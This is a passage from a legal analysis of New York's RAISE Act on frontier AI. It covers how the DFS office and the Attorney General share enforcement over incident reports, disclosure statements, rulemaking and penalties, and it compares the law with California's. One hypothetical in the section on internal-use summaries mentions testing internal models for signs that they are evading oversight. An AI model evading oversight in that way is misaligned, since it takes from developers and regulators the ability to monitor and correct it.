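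The office must review the report, but it may not notice the delay. The 72 hours run from the developer's discovery of the incident, and section 1422 requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. If the developer had discovered the same incident on 9 June, a report filed on Saturday morning would have been on time and could have looked identical. The office could solve this by adding a question about the discovery date to the form.

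Even if the office notices a problem, it can't fine the developer, because its penalties cover only registration and assessments. It can only decide whether to send the report to the Attorney General. Section 1422 lists factors the office may consider, including the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The office may also weigh risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The section sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't require the office to explain it.

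If the report reaches the Attorney General, the ASSET unit could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. A court would probably set a much lower penalty for a two-day delay that put nobody at further risk. The Attorney General would also have to prove when the developer knew enough to start the reporting period, probably from internal messages. The report stays exempt from public-records requests after the transfer, but a lawsuit would probably make the main facts public.

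If the office doesn't pass the report on, the Attorney General can still sue, because section 1427 doesn't require a referral. But the Attorney General would first have to hear about the incident from someone else, such as the injured worker, an employee or a journalist. The Act gives the Attorney General no right to demand the report from the office. Under the original version of the Act, the developer would have sent the report directly to the Attorney General.

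The office's first annual report, due in 2028, should then include the incident in anonymized form, perhaps only as part of a total count of loss-of-control incidents. The office doesn't have to disclose how many reports arrived late or how many it sent to the Attorney General, so legislators may not learn how often it makes referrals.

### Violations that only the office can see

The Attorney General depends even more on the office when violations involve internal-use summaries. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its internal models every month for signs that they are evading oversight, but its latest summary shows that the last test was five months ago. The Attorney General could sue over the broken promise, but only the office has the summary.

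The office must consider sharing the summaries it receives, but section 1422 has no similar instruction to notify the Attorney General when a summary never arrives. The office could still do so, since nothing in the Act forbids it.

The Attorney General would also need to know when the summary was due, because the office can agree to a schedule other than every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, written after the March 2026 signing, suggests that large developers consider negotiating a less frequent schedule. If the office agreed to one summary a year, the Attorney General couldn't penalize a company for skipping a quarter.

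### Can both bodies penalize a missing disclosure statement?

The DFS office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement. The Attorney General may be able to seek up to $1 million for the same failure, because the Act lets the Attorney General sue when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" required under it. Filing a disclosure statement with the office is transmitting a document, in the ordinary sense of the word.

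The wording of the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) supports this reading. The office's penalties come "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act, and the only other penalties in the Act are the ones the Attorney General can seek. If those never applied to registration failures, the phrase would have almost no effect.

A developer would have two main replies. First, legislators wrote that developers "file" disclosure statements but "transmit" internal-use summaries, which suggests that the Attorney General's power covers only the summaries. Second, legislators wrote a specific penalty for registration failures, with a hearing and a daily fine, and courts often prefer a specific provision to a general one. At $1,000 a day, the fine would take almost three years to reach the $1 million that the Attorney General could seek at once.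 It would be odd for legislators to design the smaller penalty so carefully if the larger one always applied too.

The argument that both penalties apply seems somewhat stronger, because "in addition to" counters the claim that the specific penalty replaces the general one. The same reasoning would apply to a statement with false ownership information, which is unlikely to count as a "compliant" document. It wouldn't apply to an unpaid assessment, because a payment isn't a document, so only the DFS office can penalize nonpayment.

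The Act doesn't specify which body goes first if both can act, or whether one must consider the other's penalty. When judging the severity of the violation, a court could still consider a fine the developer had already paid.

### Can the office create new grounds for a lawsuit?

The office can write rules but can penalize very little, while the Attorney General can sue but can't write rules under the Act. A rule could therefore give the Attorney General something new to enforce. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) mentions information about what happened after an incident as one possible requirement. If the office adopted a rule requiring a written follow-up report within 30 days of every critical safety incident, the Attorney General might be able to sue a large developer that didn't send one.

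The Attorney General would argue that the follow-up report is a document required "under this article", since the office's power to require it comes from the article. The wording of section 1427 helps this argument, because legislators used the wider phrase "under this article" for documents but limited the Attorney General's power over late incident reports to those required by section 1422.

The developer could answer that legislators would have mentioned rules if they had meant to include them. Courts tend to read penalties narrowly, and a company should be able to find its possible penalties in the statute. The developer could add that section 1429 only lets the office "consider" extra requirements. But if a court accepted that the rule was valid, the Attorney General would probably win, because otherwise the office could create a duty that nobody could penalize a company for violating.

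Such a rule would have limits. If the office required a telephone briefing instead of a written report, a developer that refused the briefing wouldn't have failed to transmit a document. A rule could require follow-up reports from smaller developers, but the Attorney General couldn't penalize those developers under the Act.

The office could also change incident-reporting cases by approving a federal reporting standard as an alternative to New York's. Suppose the approved standard has a 48-hour deadline, and a large developer that chose to use it reports after 60 hours. Section 1422 makes that a violation of the Act, even though the developer met New York's usual 72-hour deadline. The Attorney General could argue that the developer didn't report as section 1422 requires. The developer could reply that section 1427 doesn't make every violation of the Act a ground for a lawsuit. No federal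 incident-reporting standard existed when Davis Polk analyzed the final version, so the problem is hypothetical for now.

A federal challenge to the Act could also leave one body's powers in force without the other's. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the Act. Under the chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part. If a court struck down only the Attorney General's penalties, developers would still have to report incidents to DFS but would face no penalty under the Act for failing to do so.

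### Does DFS enforce the Act?

Both bodies enforce the Act, but early descriptions often gave that job to only one of them. In January 2026, the payments news site PYMNTS reported that enforcement authority rests with the Attorney General and described the DFS office's role as oversight. Hochul had also given the office a supporting role, writing in her approval memorandum that it would "receive these reports and help facilitate transparency and safety" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The sponsors, however, announced an office that would enforce the law.

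PYMNTS mixed two versions of the act. It reported the reduced penalties from the agreed amendments but listed court orders among the Attorney General's remedies. The original version allowed such orders, as Willkie (2025) had reported, but the final text doesn't mention them. The New York Law Journal (2025) came closer to the final arrangement. It predicted that DFS would oversee developers through rules and the enforcement tools that go with them, and that the Attorney General would bring civil actions.

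Lawyers who worked from the final text recognized that DFS has enforcement powers. Davis Polk correctly wrote that the office will enforce certain provisions and the Attorney General others. Davis Wright Tremaine went further and described "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" for DFS. "Broad" fairly describes the office's power to write rules, but not its power to penalize. The firm also wrote that fines for a first violation start at $1 million, but that is the maximum.

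### What will a financial regulator bring to the job?

Several commentators expected DFS to regulate AI developers as actively as it has regulated cybersecurity. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the department has led in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. PYMNTS cited the department's "aggressive cybersecurity examinations" and told developers to expect reviews of many documents and possibly settlements that would force them to change how they operate.

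That prediction probably overstates what DFS can do under the final text. The Act gives the office no express power to examine a developer. The office also can't penalize a company for violating its own framework, so it would have little leverage to demand operational changes in a settlement. The Attorney General can sue over such a violation and is better placed to negotiate those changes.

The comparison with cybersecurity still has some merit. Before the governor signed the original version of the act, its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, defended it in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He argued that a company that spends six months on safety tests loses customers to one that spends three, so each has a reason to cut its tests further. He wrote that minimum standards and transparency requirements had already solved this problem in cybersecurity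 by removing the competitive pressure to cut corners.

The final Act applies this idea only in part. A developer must publish and follow its own framework, but the Act sets no minimum length for safety tests, so a developer could cut its tests from six months to three if its framework allowed that. If the DFS office's additional requirements must concern reporting or publication, the office can't set a minimum either.

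Before the final text was available, Alston & Bird called the department's move beyond finance a significant expansion of its authority. DFS regulates banks and insurers, so its ability to judge the risks of an AI model may be open to doubt, but the Act requires little such judgment. Most of the office's work is registering companies, collecting reports and writing rules, which are familiar tasks for DFS. Incident reports give more reason for doubt, since the office has to understand an incident to decide whether the Attorney General should see the report.

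In a September 2026 Lawfare article about the final version, Narayan saw an advantage in the department's financial background. He proposed sharing safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have, so New York wouldn't need a new law or system. Other states would learn about incidents that their own laws might not require anyone to report. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and developers might write less candid reports if they expected many officials to read them. The office could limit this risk by sharing only some reports, since section 1422 lets it weigh trade secrets and security before it sends a report.

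### Too much discretion, or too little power?

The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the act's original version left too much to executive officials. It argued that the legislature hadn't defined the "unreasonable risk" that would bar a model's release, so the Attorney General would in effect decide what the phrase meant, with little input from legislators or the public.

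Even under the original version, a court would have made the final decision in any lawsuit. The chapter amendment removed the ban, and the Attorney General must now prove one of the four more concrete violations listed in section 1427.

The foundation's objection now applies more strongly to the DFS office, which didn't exist in the version the foundation criticized. The office can adopt rules "as needed" without a legislative vote, and a rule might expose developers to new lawsuits. Still, Davis Polk noted that the office must give notice of its rules and take comments. The legislature can also overrule the office by changing the law, and the annual report will give legislators some information to act on.

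Developers had a related complaint about vague wording. The Reason Foundation quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calling some of the original bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear". Under that version, developers would have had to wait for a lawsuit to learn how a court read an unclear term. The DFS office may help because it can clarify terms by rule before anyone sues, although a court could still disagree with its reading.

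Skadden reported in January 2026 that some safety advocates had the opposite concern, that the agreed amendments considerably watered down the bill. They had good grounds, since the amendments removed the ban and greatly reduced the penalties. In return, New York gained an office that can add reporting requirements as the technology changes, which the original version didn't provide. Whether that was a good trade depends heavily on how the office uses its rulemaking power.

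Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell in November 2026 that regulators have too little independent information. He said much of what they know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers for it. After the Hugging Face hack in July, he said, outside researchers had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. The final Act will require more disclosures, but both the DFS office and the Attorney General will still depend largely on what developers report about themselves.

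Snyder supports the RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October 2026. It would give both bodies stronger powers:

- the DFS office could limit the computing resources that developers use to train models and automate AI research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks;
- the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

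State-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, even those without large revenue. Under this bill, the office could intervene before anyone is hurt, instead of mainly collecting reports. The Reason Foundation's worry about executive discretion would apply much more strongly to a power to limit computing than to a power to require reports.

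### How does New York compare with California?

California also divides the work between two bodies. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and its Attorney General sues. As of July 2025, the New York and California bills would both have sent incident reports to the state's Attorney General (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DFS office |
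| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty in a lawsuit | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Must large developers register? | No | Yes |
| Does an agency have broad power to write rules? | No | Yes, the DFS office |
| Does the AI law protect whistleblowers? | Yes | No |

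New York's main addition is an agency with continuing duties toward a known group of companies. The DFS office will know which large developers have registered, and the assessments they pay will fund its work. It can also change what they must report without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasted this power with California, where the responsible agency has no broad power to write rules.

The New York Attorney General's ASSET unit adds a dedicated enforcement team. StateScoop contrasted this with California's recent focus on audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models. If that system works, California may learn more about the models themselves than New York, which would learn more about the companies and their paperwork.

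The RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections like California's. Davis Polk listed this among the main differences between the two laws. It could matter a good deal for enforcement, because an employee may be the Attorney General's best source if the DFS office doesn't pass on a report or a developer never files one. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, may partly make up for this. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
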